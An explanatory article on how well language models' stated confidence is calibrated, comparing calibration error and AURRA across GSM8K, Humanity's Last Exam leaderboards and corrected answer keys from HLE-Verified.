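Low confidence lowers calibration error on a hard test but raises it on an easy one. To find out whether o3 is underconfident in general, Han and colleagues tested the same four models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Models get nearly all of these right, and some of the remaining mistakes are due to wrong labels or judging errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
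|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 96.2 | 100 | 4 |
| o1 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |

o1 had the highest calibration error of the four on the exam, but here it is within a point of the best. It hardly changed its behaviour, since its mean confidence rose only from 93% to 100%. Since it gave nearly every answer 100%, its calibration error is just its error rate, and its confidence can't separate its roughly 270 mistakes from its right answers. With ties in random order, o1's AURRA would be about .964, compared with .999 for a perfect ranking.

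A small benchmark that a data scientist posted on an online forum in 2026 had a similar result. Six models estimated how many species various groups of birds contain. GPT-4o looked best calibrated by ECE, but only because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on other measures, though 54 items were too few to separate the best models.

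o3 was clearly underconfident on GSM8K. Its mean confidence was about 13 points below its accuracy, and its RMS error was much larger than that, at 24 points, so the gap must have varied a lot between answers. A small share of very low confidences could cause this. For example, a model that gave 20% to a tenth of its answers and 91% to the rest would have a mean confidence of 84% and an error of about 25 points.

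If those low confidences were mostly on wrong answers, o3 would have a better AURRA than o1 despite an error six times as large. That seems unlikely, because Han and colleagues read o3's outputs and found no obvious pattern in when it gave low confidence.

### A small change to the prompt

Han and colleagues then asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, hoping to learn why o3 sometimes reported such low confidence. o3 gave no explanation, but it no longer reported confidences below 50%. Its mean confidence rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. Its accuracy and the other models' calibration errors hardly changed.

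A published calibration error therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. o3's error was eight times o4-mini's with the first prompt and three times with the second. Their order stayed the same, but a 15-point shift is larger than many of the differences between models on the exam's leaderboard.

The prompt that helps on GSM8K might worsen calibration on the exam. If o3's confidences there stayed evenly spread but moved into the range from 50% to 100%, their mean would be about 75%, and the calibration error would be at least 55 points instead of 34. This is a guess, because Han and colleagues report results for the new prompt only on GSM8K. Anyone choosing a prompt for better calibration should test it on both hard and easy questions.

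A prompt can change AURRA only by changing the order of the confidences or creating ties. If the new prompt replaced several informative low confidences with a single higher one, o3's ranking could have worsened while its calibration error fell by more than half.

Han and colleagues also mention measuring a model's confidence by the agreement among its repeated answers instead of by the number it states. Earlier work found this method better calibrated on SimpleQA's factual questions, but Han and colleagues estimate that it would take 100 times as much computing.

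### Easy and hard questions together

All four models were more confident on GSM8K than on Humanity's Last Exam. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are not completely uncalibrated, but it is even better evidence about how well the models' confidence ranks their answers.

If a test had equal numbers of questions from both sources, and o1 gave every answer its average confidence for that source (93% on the exam and 100% on GSM8K), the 7-point difference would be enough to rank all the GSM8K answers first. AURRA would be .83, close to the .86 of a perfect ranking and far above the .52 of uninformative confidence. The calibration error would still be 60 points, because o1 would be 85 points too confident on the exam questions, which make up half the test.

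An operator could therefore separate school problems from research-level ones very successfully by setting a cut-off on o1's confidence between 93% and 100%. Within the exam, where nearly all the questions are hard, the same confidence might be useless. A published AURRA applies only to a similar mix of questions.

### The leaderboard in December 2026

Models have become much more accurate since these tests. In early December 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' page for the original exam had an accuracy of 54.80% and a calibration error of 39. The next two models had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The model with an error of 51, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has the same figures in a table of Scale Labs results from May 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place with 46.12%, has no published calibration error.

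The leaderboard doesn't show mean confidence, but accuracy plus calibration error gives an estimate. This sum is an upper bound, because RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. For the four OpenAI models that Han and colleagues tested on the exam, the sum is slightly below the actual mean confidence each time, by at most 3 points, which fits the possible undercounting. The sum could be much too high for a model whose gap between confidence and accuracy varies a lot between answers.

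The next table applies this to several models. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
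| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Second place, December 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 67 |
| First place, December 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 94 |

Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, calibration error fell by 37 points and accuracy rose by 42. If an overconfident model always states the same confidence, its calibration error falls by one point for every point of accuracy it gains. The accuracy gain is therefore enough to explain the whole improvement in calibration error, and these figures don't show that the newer model states lower confidence.

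The current leader also has a lower calibration error than GPT-5, which topped Scale Labs' leaderboard in August 2025, but the leader's accuracy is 29.5 points higher. If it were as confident as GPT-5, its error would be around 20 instead of 39, so it probably states higher confidence than GPT-5 did.

As scores rise, even a model that always reports 100% confidence will start to look well calibrated. In September 2026 the exam's creators released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. The best score on it in Scale Labs' October overview was 60.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 80.2%. A model with that accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 20, the same as the second-placed model on the original exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the company's testing methods, already lists the original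 exam as a legacy evaluation and uses Diamond instead.

### An error of 20 against an error of 51

Comparing two models of equal accuracy removes this problem. At Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy, stating 100% confidence in every answer would produce an error of 53.6. Its actual error of 51 suggests that it was nearly certain of most of its answers, although more than half were wrong. The second-placed model can't have had a mean confidence much above 67%. The second-placed model is clearly the better choice for a user who treats stated confidence as a probability, and the difference in error is far too large to be chance.

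These figures are much less useful to an operator who wants the model to abstain on some questions. The second-placed model would have an error of 20 if it gave every answer 66.5% confidence, and its AURRA would then be .465. It would have the same error if it gave 80% confidence to every right answer and 20% to every wrong one, but its AURRA would be .82. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could also have an AURRA of .82 with its error of 51, for instance if it gave 100% confidence to right answers and 70% to wrong ones. So either model could be much better than the other at selecting which questions to answer.

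Scale Labs explains on its leaderboard that a well-calibrated model's average confidence should be similar to its accuracy. But a model can meet that condition and still be badly calibrated, as scorer D was on the thousand questions.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of the apparent overconfidence on the exam comes from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for a fraction $e$ of the questions, and the judge rejects every right answer to those questions. If a calibrated model answers with confidence $c$, the judge accepts the answer with probability $c(1-e)$, so the model appears overconfident by $ec$. If the key were wrong for 18% of questions, answers given at 90% confidence would be marked right only 74% of the time. Even a model that was always right and certain would have a calibration error of 18 and an AURRA of .82.

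Estimates of the actual share vary. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that published research directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's creators then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Experts who disagree with an answer may be mistaken. Neither review covered mathematics, the exam's largest subject.

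One of the disputed questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that confidently named a gas from those lists would be marked wrong.

The way the exam was built makes wrong answer keys more likely. The difficulty filter kept only questions where the models' answers didn't match the key, so a question with a wrong key passed even when the models answered it correctly. Reviewers also didn't have to check a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

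Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam with the help of subject experts and language models. They accepted 668 questions without changes, corrected 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. They then compared models on the original and corrected versions, using only questions without images and averaging accuracy over five attempts per question. Some of the results, in percent:

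| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 40 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 73 | 63 |

For each model, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose. Mean confidence on the full set barely changed, so the models looked better calibrated mainly because the judge accepted more of their answers.

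The effect was much larger on questions whose problem or answer had needed correcting. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Comparing these gains with those on the full set implies that the corrected questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

These corrections may somewhat favour answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used language models to find suspicious keys and suggest repairs. But human experts made the final decisions, and models from competing companies gained similar amounts. Even if every correction is right, wrong keys account for only 7 to 10 points of the calibration errors in the table. Errors of 32 to 63 points remain, although some of the uncertain questions may also have wrong keys.

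Flawed questions can also affect AURRA. Zhai and colleagues found that models were 2 to 11 points more confident, on average, after experts repaired a faulty problem statement. Faulty wording therefore lowers confidence a little, which should move those questions down the ranking. A clear question with a wrong answer key has no faulty wording to lower confidence, so the model's answer may stay near the top of the ranking, where AURRA gives mistakes the most weight.

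The exam's creators now maintain a version called HLE-Rolling, which they update in response to feedback. According to Scale Labs, the release of September 17, 2026 followed a year of internal checks and reviews by outside experts. It also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. Correcting answer keys lowers the calibration error of an overconfident model, while adding harder questions raises it. Evaluators would have to run a new model and an older one on the same release of HLE-Rolling to compare their calibration errors.
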